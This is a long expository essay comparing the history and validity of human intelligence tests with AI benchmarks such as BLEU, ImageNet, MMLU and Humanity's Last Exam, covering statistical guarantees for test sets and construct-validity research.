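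Papineni and colleagues expected BLEU to misjudge some single sentences, but they thought its errors would average out over a large test set. They checked this against human judgments of five sets of translations from Chinese, three by commercial systems and two by people. BLEU ranked the five in the same order as the human judges did, and its scores had a correlation of 0.99 with the ratings of judges who read only English and 0.96 with those of bilingual judges. These correlations are impressive for such a simple formula, but they rest on only five data points. The two human translators also scored far above the machines, which helps to produce a high correlation, so the result is weak evidence that BLEU can distinguish between two good systems.

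DARPA's translation programme used BLEU in annual evaluations run by NIST, and researchers began reporting gains in BLEU without showing any translations. From 2003, many also tuned their systems automatically to maximise the score. On the whole, the translations improved, though this tuning could have produced nonsense that scored well.

In 2005, however, the entry that human judges ranked first in NIST's Arabic-to-English evaluation came sixth on BLEU. Across all seven entries, BLEU accounted for only 14% of the variation in how much of the meaning the judges thought each translation preserved. Without the judges' top-ranked entry, the figure was 87%. English speakers who knew no Arabic had produced that entry by choosing between machine translations of each phrase and editing the result. The other six came from statistical systems of much the same design, most of them tuned to BLEU. Callison-Burch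 and colleagues found that BLEU scores were also far too low for Systran, a system built on hand-written rules. Their results suggest that BLEU can be used to compare versions of one kind of system but may mislead when the systems work differently, as when a new approach is compared with an established one.

Researchers knew all this by 2006, but most kept using BLEU. *BLEU Deconstructed* (2013) reported that even a simplified version of the formula agreed better with human judgements, yet the original stayed in use. Benjamin Marie, Atsushi Fujita and Raphael Rubino found that nearly 99% of 769 translation papers from 2010 to 2020 used BLEU, and about three quarters used no other metric. In 2018 the original BLEU paper won an award for lasting influence. The organisers of the field's yearly comparison of metrics subtitled their 2022 results "Stop Using BLEU" and recommended neural networks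 trained on human ratings. BLEU had dominated for about twenty years, largely because researchers needed a BLEU score to compare a new result with old ones.

### The Netflix Prize

On 2 October 2006 Netflix, then a company that rented DVDs by post, offered $1 million to anyone who could predict its customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own system, Cinematch. It released about 100 million ratings, on a scale of one to five stars, that 480,189 customers had given to 17,770 films. Netflix measured accuracy by the root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. Cinematch's error was 0.9525 stars, so the winner had to reduce it to about 0.857.

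Netflix withheld some of the ratings, using one part for a public leaderboard and another to decide the prize. It kept results on the second part secret so that teams could not tailor their systems to it. Over nearly three years, 5,169 teams made 44,014 submissions. BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, a team led by researchers from AT&T, passed the 10% mark in June 2009 and won with an error of 0.8567. A rival team matched that error to four decimal places but submitted about twenty minutes later.

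Netflix never deployed the winning system. Orr and Kang describe it as 104 algorithms joined by a neural network, and Netflix's engineers decided that the extra accuracy did not justify the work of running it. Netflix had also launched streaming in 2007 and could now see what people watched, paused and abandoned, which was more useful to it than predicting how many stars they would give. The contest was still useful to Netflix, which had put two algorithms from an earlier entry into service. But the contest's target measured only part of what Netflix wanted and left out cost and complexity.

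The format remained in use after the prize ended. Kaggle, a competition platform that Google later bought, has hosted more than 600 contests with shared data, hidden test sets and live leaderboards. More than 2,500 teams entered a contest that opened in 2023 on detecting essays written by language models.

### ImageNet

ImageNet began as an attempt to collect pictures for a large share of the nouns in English. Its creators took categories from WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning, and searched the photo site Flickr for candidates. About 49,000 online workers in 167 countries checked whether each picture matched its category. Labeling so many pictures by older methods would have been far too expensive.

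The benchmark most researchers call ImageNet is a smaller version of the full dataset, used in an annual competition from 2010 to 2017. It has 1,000 categories, of which 118 are dog breeds and only three are kinds of person (groom, baseball player and scuba diver). The organisers included many similar categories because researchers at the time wanted to work on fine distinctions. A system that does well on ImageNet is therefore very good at telling terriers apart, a skill most people would not consider the main part of seeing.

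In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet competition with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. An answer counted as correct if the right label was among a system's five best guesses. According to Koch and Peterson, AlexNet's design was nearly identical to a network LeCun had built in 1989. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton had made it much larger, with 60 million adjustable numbers, and trained it on graphics chips made for video games.

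Before AlexNet, most researchers considered neural networks troublesome and outdated. Its margin in the ImageNet contest was too large to attribute to luck or careful tuning, and work on neural networks grew rapidly from 2013. Years later, researchers built a new ImageNet test set and found that systems that did better on the old images generally did better on the new ones too, although all of them scored lower. The contest had therefore identified a better method, despite the oddities in its categories. Some scholars think the contest's success also narrowed AI research.

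Benchmark-driven research also gained recognition outside AI. Freiesleben and Zezulka call the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry awarded to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper the first Nobel Prize for such research. Their program for predicting the shapes of proteins had far outperformed all earlier methods in CASP, a contest in which entrants predict structures before the experimental results are public. CASP is close to the strictest form of the common task framework, because the answers come from experiments and nobody can find them online beforehand.

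### From GLUE to Humanity's Last Exam

Language researchers had a separate benchmark for each task until 2018, when GLUE combined nine of them into one average. Its tasks included deciding whether two questions meant the same thing and whether one sentence followed from another. GLUE stands for General Language Understanding Evaluation, a much broader claim than its tasks supported. Systems passed its estimate of human performance in about a year. Its creators replaced it with SuperGLUE in 2019, explaining that recent progress had "eroded headroom", and systems passed the human average on the new benchmark by early 2021.

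Church and Alonso (2024), in *Emerging trends*, report an analysis that casts doubt on the second victory. It was done by John Mashey, who helped create the standard benchmarks for computer processors. Mashey looked at ERNIE 3.0, a Chinese model that scored 90.6 against 89.8 for people. People did better on four of the eight tasks, and they would have led overall without one task that had unusual scores. Mashey also questioned averaging different kinds of score, such as plain accuracy and measures that combine two types of error, as if they had the same units.

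In 2020, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a harder test than earlier ones, with nearly 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Random guessing would score about 25%. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9% that year, and its GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023.

Saturation makes a benchmark useless for comparing models well before any of them reaches 100%. Leads near the top shrink to a point or two, which could easily be luck, and mistakes in the answer key matter more. A 2024 check estimated that about 6.5% of MMLU questions contained errors, so a model that scores 93% might have lost most of the points it missed by disagreeing with the key. Developers also have a reason to move to another benchmark, because a new model can't score much higher than the last one if that one was already close to 100%.

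Replacement benchmarks have used expert-level questions. GPQA, released in late 2023, has 448 science questions. People with or pursuing doctorates in the subject scored 65%, while skilled outsiders with web access scored only 34%. GPT-4 scored 39%, but leading models passed 90% by the end of 2025. Humanity's Last Exam, released in January 2025, has about 2,500 questions from specialists around the world. No leading model reached 10% at first, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.5% in November 2025.

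The opening scores were low partly because of how the questions were selected. Humanity's Last Exam tried candidate questions on leading models and kept those the models got wrong. The army psychologists of 1917 had likewise set their time limits so that few recruits could finish. Selecting questions this way is sensible because it leaves room for improvement, but a score of 5% then mainly shows that the selection worked, not how far the models are from expert knowledge in general.

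Some newer tests require systems to do more than answer questions. In SWE-bench Verified, they repair real software, and in ARC-AGI, which reached its third version in 2026, they work out unfamiliar games. NIST's July 2026 programme uses hidden datasets, a return to the arrangement the agency ran for DARPA forty years ago.

### Launches and markets

Researchers reported scores to DARPA as their funder, but AI companies now publicize them to everyone. When Google announced its Gemini models in December 2023, it cited results on more than 50 benchmarks and claimed the best score on 30. Its most prominent claim was that Gemini Ultra was the first model to beat human experts on MMLU, scoring 90.0% against their 89.8%. MMLU's creators had estimated the human figure, partly from the scores of top candidates in real exams.

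Whether Gemini Ultra outscored GPT-4 depended on the testing procedure. Gemini Ultra got its 90.0% by working through each question 32 times, with a rule for choosing the final answer, while GPT-4's published 86.4% came from a single answer after five worked examples. Gemini Ultra fell behind, at 83.7%, when it was given the same five examples. With the more elaborate procedure, GPT-4 scored 87.3%, still below Gemini Ultra's 90.0%. Google's technical report included all four figures.

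OpenAI had used human examinations in much the same way. In March 2023 it announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam, the test for American lawyers, with a score around the top 10% of candidates. This ranking compared the model with a reference group, which benchmarks usually lack. But Eric Martínez, a researcher at MIT, found that the percentile seemed to come from the February sitting, when many candidates are retaking an exam they have failed. Compared with July candidates, GPT-4 was below the 69th percentile. The same answers ranked lower against a different group, just as the draftees of 1917 had looked dull only in comparison with Terman's Californians.

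Orr and Kang argue that companies use benchmark scores to generate hype and investment. The effect on investors is hard to isolate because they also look at revenue, staff and costs, but the market's reaction to the Chinese company DeepSeek gives some idea of it. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that scored 79.8% on a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, against 79.2% for OpenAI's o1. It had earlier reported spending less than $6 million on the final training run of the model R1 was built on. On 27 January the chip maker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, as investors wondered whether AI would need as many expensive chips as they had assumed. The low cost was the main shock, but it would have worried few people if they had not concluded from the scores that R1 was about as good as o1.

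Some leaderboards have become businesses. LMArena began as a university project. Its visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the site ranks models by these votes. It raised $100 million from investors in May 2025.

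## The view that measures are justified by ranking and prediction

Mental tests and AI benchmarks both came into wide use before researchers had agreed on what intelligence is. Many of their defenders think this did no harm. In their view, a measure is justified if it ranks people or systems correctly and the ranking helps predict something else, such as success at school or how well a method will work on new data. Binet came close to this view in 1905, when he said that, for practical purposes, ranking children was as good as measuring them.

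### Boring's definition

The best-known version of the argument in psychology is Boring's *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*, a short article in the *New Republic* in 1923. Lippmann had attacked the tests in the same magazine, but according to a note, Boring wrote his article before Lippmann's latest series appeared and was not replying to it.

Boring started from what testers had observed. People get very different scores on a test and can't change them much by trying again. A second test spreads the same people out in nearly the same way, and children keep roughly the same rank in their group as they grow up. The tests therefore seem to measure some stable capacity. Boring proposed to call it intelligence and, to begin with, to define it only as the capacity to do well on an intelligence test. He would have preferred a technical term, because people ordinarily mean much more by "intelligence".

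People often quote the definition as if the argument ended there, but it was only the first step. Next, psychologists give the same people an intelligence test and some other task, and calculate the correlation. If it is high, they have learned that intelligence in the narrow sense has something to do with the other task, and they can widen the meaning of the word a little. Boring gave the example of a correlation of 60%, which he interpreted as a capacity made up of 60% intelligence and 40% some special ability. (Statisticians today would usually square the correlation and say that the two share 36% of their variance, so his reading exaggerates the overlap.)

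The same method showed that intelligence was only part of the mind. The parts of a test, such as arithmetic and verbal relations, correlate less with each other than whole tests do. Boring explained this by saying that each part depends on a common factor and a special ability, and that the special abilities cancel out in the total. He compared the common factor to power in physics, which is the amount of work done in a given time, and the special abilities to machines that run on it. Some competent army surgeons had scored low on the tests, but he thought they had all the knowledge and skill the army needed and had just taken longer to acquire it.

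Boring's narrow definition let him avoid several of Terman's claims. He took the average mental age of fourteen to mean only that one capacity stops growing in adolescence, much as height stops at about twenty. He believed a child's relative standing was largely settled by age five, but left open whether heredity, conditions in the womb or infancy had settled it. He was less careful with the comparison to power. His correlations showed that the tests had something in common, but not that a single thing drives them all.

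### Operationism

Four years later the Harvard physicist Percy Bridgman turned a similar idea into a general doctrine called *operationism*. His laboratory had reached pressures at which every gauge broke down, so he had to ask what "pressure" meant when nobody could measure it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), he answered that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". Measuring a goalpost with a ruler and measuring the distance to the moon by timing light are different operations, so strictly speaking they involve two concepts of length. Bridgman allowed scientists to use one name for both as long as the two methods gave the same number wherever both could be used.

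Verhaegh, a philosopher at Tilburg University, has found that Boring and the psychologist B. F. Skinner were applying Bridgman's ideas at Harvard before Stanley Smith Stevens published the movement's best-known psychology papers in 1935. According to *Measuring Minds*, Stevens wanted psychologists to define all their concepts by public operations.

Boring's definition, like Bridgman's, lets a procedure fix the meaning of the word. But when two procedures agreed, Bridgman saw a practical reason to keep one name, while Boring saw evidence of a common factor. A strict operationist would say that the Stanford-Binet and Army Alpha define two concepts. The pupil who scored 90, 95 and 111 on three IQ tests would then have three different attributes, and it would make no sense to ask which score was closest to the truth. Philosophers and psychologists now mostly regard operationism as extreme and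 outdated. Boring's version is easier to defend because he meant the narrow definition to be temporary.

Neither version requires a theory of intelligence in advance. Suppose a school finds that test scores correlate at 0.45 with teachers' ratings of schoolwork, as Terman's did. In standardised scores (z), the simplest prediction is

predicted z for schoolwork = 0.45 × z on the test

A pupil two standard deviations above average on the test should be about 0.9 standard deviations above average in schoolwork. Without deciding what intelligence is, the school can check such predictions against what happens, compare them with predictions from last year's marks, and drop the test if the marks do better.

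### A shared test in place of an argument

In AI, the linguist Mark Liberman, the statistician David Donoho and the computer scientist Moritz Hardt have made a similar case for benchmarks. One advantage they see is that a shared test ends disputes, as DARPA's contests did in speech recognition. Hardt calls this the "iron rule" of machine learning, after the philosopher Michael Strevens's account of how modern science settles arguments by evidence. A new method has to beat the best earlier score, however its inventor came up with it.

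A shared test also helps outsiders. An abstract from the 2011 meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) says DARPA's common tasks began as a guard against fraud. It suggests that their most important effects may have been to lower barriers to entry and speed up communication between researchers. A newcomer can test a good idea with the data and a computer, without first persuading a funder or a famous laboratory.

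The third advantage is that small gains add up. In Liberman's experience, error rates fell by a fixed percentage each year until they approached a floor, which depended on the task and the quality of the data. If a system starts with an error rate of 30% and researchers cut it by a tenth each year, it will fall to about 10.5% after ten years, even though it never drops by more than three percentage points in a single year. Without a common test, researchers would have had trouble telling which of these small changes were improvements.

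Donoho argued that the fields where machine learning has succeeded are essentially those that used the common task framework systematically. This is weaker evidence for the framework than it seems, because funders and researchers may have chosen tasks that were easy to score and already looked promising, and such tasks might have progressed rapidly anyway.

### Rankings and scores

Hardt, of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, accepts most criticisms of benchmarks. In his essay *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, he lists the complaints that they narrow research, invite gaming, reinforce biases, exploit the workers who label the data and don't carry over to the real world, and then writes, "All of this is true." He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" because researchers put test data on the internet after statisticians had advised keeping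 it locked away.

Hardt defends benchmarks by pointing to how they rank models. When researchers build a new test set, the scores change but the ranking mostly stays the same, so he considers rankings the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes an experiment in which popular image models kept their ranking even on ImageNot, a dataset designed to differ from ImageNet as much as possible.

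A benchmark might only need to rank models correctly. Suppose three models score 90%, 85% and 80% on one set of photographs, and 79%, 73% and 67% on a slightly harder set. Someone who expected the best model to label 90% of the harder photographs correctly would be wrong by 11 points, but could still have used the first scores to choose the best model.

Even a critical paper, *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025), agrees that benchmarks can reliably rank models if the models learn from the same training data and the tasks are related. Language models usually fail the first condition because developers train them on different text. A model may rank higher because it has seen more material like the test, even if the test itself was not in its training data. Hardt compares this to a weaker student who beats a stronger one by cramming. He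 suggests giving every model the same task-specific training before the test to prepare them equally. He also thinks that the stable rankings of the ImageNet era do not extend to benchmarks that combine many tasks, so his defence is strongest for an older kind of benchmark than the ones AI companies now advertise.

### What a hidden test set guarantees

There is also a mathematical argument for trusting a test set, even one that scores a huge number of models. Suppose researchers fix a model before anyone sees the test items, and the n items are a random draw from all the items of that kind. The model's true accuracy is the share it would get right over all of them. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the chance that the score differs from the true accuracy by more than ε:

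chance of a larger error ≤ 2e^(−2ε²n)

With k models, the chance that at least one score is off by more than ε can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, which is at most 2k × e^(−2ε²n). Lecture notes from Columbia University set this step as an exercise. If d is the risk one is willing to accept, setting the expression equal to d and solving for ε gives

ε = √( ln(2k/d) ÷ (2n) )

With probability of at least 1 − d, all k scores are within ε of the true accuracies. For d = 0.05 the bounds, in percentage points, are:

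| Number of models | 500 items | 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 10.3 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.2 | 3.0 |

Going from one model to a million only about doubles the error bound, because k is inside a logarithm. The bound also applies to rankings. If every score on the 10,000-item test is within 3 points of the truth, any two models whose scores are more than 6 points apart are in the right order, and this holds for all pairs among a million models at once. The bound can't confirm a one-point lead, the kind of small gain that Liberman's argument depends on. Comparing two models question by question gives a tighter result, and Hoeffding's inequality gives wider margins than necessary. For a single model that gets 80% of 500 questions right, it gives a margin of 6.1 points, while the usual standard error gives 3.5.

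### When builders see the scores

The guarantee requires researchers to fix all the models in advance. In practice they look at a score, change the model and try again, so the later models depend on the test set.

Hardt and Recht show how badly this can go with a test whose items each have two possible answers. A builder submits many programs that guess at random, keeps those that score slightly above 50% by luck, and combines them into a new program that gives the majority's answer. Each program kept guessed slightly more than half of the test items correctly, and the vote magnifies that advantage. With 10,000 items and 1,000 random programs, the combined program should score about 57%, and with 10,000 programs about 71%. On new items it would still get only 50%. If the builder had chosen all the programs before seeing any scores, a gap of 7 points between the test score and accuracy on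 new items would have been extremely unlikely.

In general, the worst-case error grows with √(k/n) when builders adapt and with √((ln k)/n) when they don't. The proof that the error can't get much worse uses the same formula as before. A score on n items can take n + 1 values, and the builder might respond to each with a different model. After k rounds, the builder could have reached any of up to (n + 1)^k models, and the bound has to cover them all. For 100 models on 10,000 items, the bound widens from 2.0 points to 21.5.

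Model rankings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet largely held up on new test sets, although by this reasoning popular benchmarks should have become useless long ago. More than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories.

One explanation is that the models resemble each other. If two models each got 80% of items right and their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss only 4% of items. Horia Mania and colleagues found in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) that ImageNet models agree far more than their accuracy would imply. Trying a hundred similar models is in effect like trying far fewer different ones, so there is less chance that one will score well on the test set by luck.

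Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, proved that the worst-case error is smaller when there are many categories. For 500 submissions (k) on 50,000 items (n), √(k/n) is 0.1, while their limit for 1,000 categories is about 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms in both cases. Knowing that an answer is wrong identifies the right one when there are two options, but reveals very little when there are 1,000.

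Researchers' habits may also help, because they mostly care whether a model beats the previous best and seldom publish one that doesn't. Hardt and Recht describe a leaderboard method called the Ladder that turns this habit into a rule. It announces a new score only if the model beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. With a margin of one percentage point, the announced score can change at most 100 times, however many models people submit, so builders learn much less about the test set. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues have proposed adding random noise to the reported results, which in the worst case allows roughly the square of the usual number of submissions.

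Hardt and Recht do not think that similarity and publishing habits fully explain why the benchmarks survived. Both are also facts about how researchers have behaved so far, and the random-guessing trick would still work against an ordinary leaderboard if someone tried it.

### The objection that nobody knows what is being ranked

Even a perfectly stable ranking can measure the wrong thing. The guarantees above establish only that the order would hold on more items of the same kind. Freiesleben and Zezulka agree that this is a strong result, since it can show which of several models or training methods makes fewer errors on a defined task, but they require separate evidence for broader claims.

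Boring's definition faces a sharper form of the objection, because if intelligence is whatever the tests test, nobody can complain that a test measures it badly. Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom defend the definition in *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously* (2014), though they say psychology students learn early on that it is silly. They suggest that abilities such as memory and language may strengthen each other as a child develops. If so, there may be no single thing called intelligence for a test to measure badly. An IQ would then be an index, like the Dow Jones Industrial Average, which summarises share prices but does not cause them. People choose an index because it is useful, and the best intelligence test is the one that best predicts success at school, at work or in society.

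A defender of Hardt's position could reply similarly. An engineer choosing between two designs wants to know which will do better, and can learn this from the benchmark if the order holds on other data.

This reply works well when someone names an outcome and checks the predictions against it. But different outcomes may favour different tests, so somebody has to decide which outcome matters, and correlations can't settle that. Van der Maas and colleagues also accept that an index of intelligence might include the number of books a person owns, which is consistent with their view because it might well improve the predictions. Most people would object that owning books is not intelligence, but this objection requires some idea of intelligence beyond what the test predicts.

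## The view that a score means only what has been validated

The objection that owning books is not intelligence assumes that intelligence is more than whatever improves a prediction. The American Psychological Association's rules of 1954 had introduced the term "construct validity" for tests of such attributes. A year later, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, two members of the committee that wrote the rules, explained how a publisher could show that a test measured an attribute of this kind.

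### A network of laws

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) distinguishes construct validity from three other kinds. A test has predictive validity if its scores correlate with a later outcome, and concurrent validity if they correlate with something measured at the same time, such as a psychiatrist's diagnosis. It has content validity if its items fairly sample a defined domain, such as the words in a spelling course. Construct validity matters when neither an outcome nor a set of items fully captures the quality the tester wants to measure.

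"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" imagines a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. Using the scores to predict sweating requires no interpretation of what the test measures. But if someone says it measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can answer that it may measure academic ambition, since ambitious students also sweat over bad marks. Further evidence helps to decide between these interpretations. The scores correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at 0.55 with how much painful electric shocks disrupt a person's thinking. They hardly correlate with career aims, which counts against the view that the test measures ambition.

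Cronbach and Meehl called such a web of relations a *nomological network*, from the Greek word for law. Its laws connect constructs with each other and with things people can observe, and a construct gets its meaning from its place among them. Physicists speak of the temperature of both the sun and a room, though no thermometer works for both, because their theory ties the different methods of measurement to one quantity. Bridgman's operationism was stricter about using one name for what is measured in different ways.

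The network also lets psychologists trust a test more than the evidence that first supported it. They accepted Binet's scale because its scores tended to agree with teachers' judgements. By 1955, if three teachers complained that a child with an IQ of 135 was stupid, psychologists would trust the score and ask what had misled the teachers or held the child back. Cronbach and Meehl compare this with the thermometer, which people first trusted because it agreed with their sense of touch. But people came to rely on thermometers because of exact regularities, such as constant melting points, and a theory of why mercury expands. Intelligence testing had nothing so precise, so the comparison makes the IQ test look better supported than it was. The same reasoning could also lead psychologists to keep a bad test by explaining away good evidence against it. Cronbach and Meehl did insist that testers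 abandon a claim after repeated failures, but a single failed prediction does not show whether the test or the theory is at fault.

They also wanted testers to state how valid a test is, not just whether it is valid. Suppose creativity is defined as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Squaring 0.40 gives 0.16, so at least 16% of the reliable variation in scores has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires creativity, about 36% of the variation probably reflects creativity. The share that reflects creativity therefore lies between 36% and 84%.

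In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske turned part of this programme into a routine check. A researcher measures several constructs, each by several methods. Different measures of one construct should agree (*convergent validity*), and they should agree more than measures of different constructs do (*discriminant validity*). *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* (Schimmack, 2021) gives an example that fails this check. Mothers, fathers and teachers rated whether children listened and whether they were organised, two items used in assessing attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Mothers' and teachers' ratings of listening correlated at 0.45, but teachers' ratings of listening and of organisation correlated at 0.70, so the ratings depended more on who gave them than on which behaviour was rated.

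### Consequences, arguments and causes

In 1989 the psychologist Samuel Messick brought all kinds of validity under construct validity and included the social consequences of using the scores. If a wordy mathematics test keeps pupils who are still learning English out of advanced classes, the harm counts against the test's validity, because it comes from something the test measures by mistake. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) similarly ask whether an emphasis on olympiad mathematics leads AI developers to neglect other kinds of reasoning.

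Robert Lissitz and Karen Samuelsen objected in 2007 that a single, all-embracing concept of validity hides the differences between uses. A test that reliably predicts who will do well in linear algebra may be good enough for choosing students, even if nobody agrees on what it measures. Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh (2017) separate what it means for a test to be valid from how anyone could know and when people should use the scores. They complain that the broader theories had neglected the first question. All sides can agree that someone should look for harm, but an accurate test can also do harm, and calling it invalid makes it harder to see where the harm comes from.

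Michael Kane made Messick's programme more manageable by having the tester write out each inference between the test answers and the final conclusion, with the assumptions it needs, and then look for evidence for and against each assumption. Kane compared the inferences to the spans of a bridge. If one fails, the argument doesn't reach its conclusion, so it makes sense to check the weakest first. Long arguments are also riskier than they look. If four inferences each have a 90% chance of being sound, independently, the chance that all four are sound is only 66%.

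In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) objects that Kane's approach shows researchers how to defend the claim that a score reflects a construct such as reasoning, but gives little help in deciding what that construct is. Kane accepted that claims about theoretical constructs usually also need a nomological network.

In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) proposed a simpler definition, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Validity is then a fact about the test, whether or not anyone has evidence for it, and no correlation is large enough to establish it. Schimmack mentions that cities with more churches have more murders, because both numbers rise with population. The number of churches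 is a crude measure of population, because population partly determines how many churches a city has, but it does not measure violence, even if it predicts murders well.

Ten years later Borsboom helped to write the defence of Boring's definition of intelligence. The two positions are compatible, because if no single attribute causes people's scores, an IQ test can't be a valid measure of one but can still be a useful index. The causal definition requires researchers to show that the attribute exists, which is controversial even in the case of people. Freiesleben considers this too much to ask for language models. Researchers have found parts of a model that carry out addition or represent the Golden Gate Bridge, but he sees nothing comparable yet for an ability as broad as reasoning.

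### Grover's museum

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) compares benchmarks of general ability to a museum in the Sesame Street book that inspired the paper's title. In the book, Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the whole wide world. It has a room for carrots, another for things you find on a wall, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

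GLUE's creators informally asked colleagues for ideas for the 2018 collection of language tasks, then narrowed the 30 proposals largely on practical grounds, such as licences, file formats and whether systems still had room to improve. No theory of language guided the choice. The tasks were all in English and did little to test negation or what speakers imply without saying. Yet in 2021 Microsoft called beating the human score on GLUE's successor "an important milestone toward general AI". ImageNet has a similar gap between name and contents: 45% of the images in its 2011 version came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India.

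Raji and colleagues conclude that no dataset can measure general ability, and that adding more tasks won't help. They would keep benchmarks for well-defined practical tasks and study broader abilities through audits, error analyses and test items written to probe particular weaknesses. Their conclusion goes further than their evidence. Every test is finite, but pollsters can learn about millions of voters from a sample of a thousand because they have defined the population they sample from. The problem with GLUE was that nobody had defined the full set of language tasks that its nine tasks were supposed to represent.

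### What 445 papers reported

The review by Bean and colleagues shows roughly how common such problems are. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model then discarded those clearly off the subject, leaving 522. Twenty-nine experts read these and kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. For each paper, a reviewer recorded how it defined its construct, chose its items, scored the answers and supported its claims.

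| Feature of the benchmark | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Defines what it measures | 78.2% |
| Scores at least some answers by exact match | 81.3% |
| Reuses items from earlier benchmarks | 42.6% |
| Compares results with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Compares results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Chooses at least some items at random from a defined set | 17.1% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

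Although the figure for definitions is high, 47.8% of the definitions were of something contested, such as "harmlessness", so two benchmarks with the same label may measure different things. Cronbach and Meehl had warned that if one psychologist takes aggressiveness to mean attacking people and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second that a test is valid will convince the first that it isn't.

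The review covers only what researchers wrote in their papers, and a benchmark may be better or worse than its paper suggests. It also leaves out benchmarks that companies released outside conferences. Most papers had only one main reviewer, and when two people reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement was moderate (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Small differences between the percentages therefore mean little, but the overall finding that nearly every paper had weaknesses probably doesn't depend on them.

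### Putting the labels to the test

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied Campbell and Fiske's idea to AI benchmarks. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure. Eight either failed to separate the models or gave unreliable rankings because of answer formatting. For the other 48, they asked whether benchmarks in the same group ranked the models similarly.

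Rankings from benchmarks labelled "reasoning" often matched those from "knowledge" benchmarks as closely as they matched each other. Rankings from many safety benchmarks with the same label hardly matched at all. As with the parents and teachers, the method mattered. In one analysis, sharing an answer format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as sharing a concept.

BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, looks mislabelled. In a typical item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that this can't be determined from the text. A biased model might pick John, but so might a model that reasons badly, and accuracy rankings on BBQ agreed better with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. This matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that AI companies report for a new model. The same comparison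 can also support a label, as it did for OR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests. Its results agreed much better with other tests of excessive refusal than with tests of reasoning or knowledge.

These results don't show that reasoning and knowledge are the same in a language model. Some models may be better at nearly everything, which would make any two tests of ability agree, and Desai and colleagues did not remove this effect. Weak agreement among bias benchmarks may mean that "bias" covers several different problems. But a developer who reports a reasoning score as distinct from a knowledge score needs evidence that these benchmarks don't provide.

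### Scores plus assumptions

Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt Kane's approach to benchmarks and write its central rule as

M ∧ A → I

Measurements support an inference only when combined with assumptions. Researchers check those assumptions, then narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

Anyone who concludes from ImageNet scores that a system is good at classifying images, for example, has to assume that the scoring rule rewards good classification. ImageNet allows five guesses, so if the label is "miniature schnauzer", a system that guesses miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel and fan gets full credit. A system that guesses two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign gets none, even if the photograph shows a dog on a street. About a fifth of ImageNet's pictures have more than one plausible label. Because of such problems, Freiesleben and Zezulka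 give up the claim about error rates and keep a claim about rankings, which is close to Hardt's conclusion in his defence of benchmarks.

Interpreting a low score also requires assumptions. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, researchers used 15 years of data on more than 4,200 American families to predict how the children were doing at 15. On a scale where 0 means no better than guessing the average and 1 means perfect, the best of 160 models scored 0.19 for school grades and 0.23 for whether the family was in hardship. These scores show that the models did badly with these data. To conclude that young people's lives are unpredictable, we must also assume that the sample was large enough, the models were varied enough, and the survey covered the things that matter.

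Freiesleben thinks researchers should work out a network for a construct like reasoning before they write a benchmark. He suggests borrowing one from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which arranges human abilities in three layers, with narrow tasks such as continuing a number sequence at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle, and a general factor at the top. Researchers would build a benchmark for each narrow task, combine the results into a reasoning score, and check whether that score correlates with other abilities as the theory predicts. For instance, it should rise with working memory but not with emotional intelligence. Researchers can easily give a language model dozens of tests, whereas psychologists can seldom give that many to the same people.

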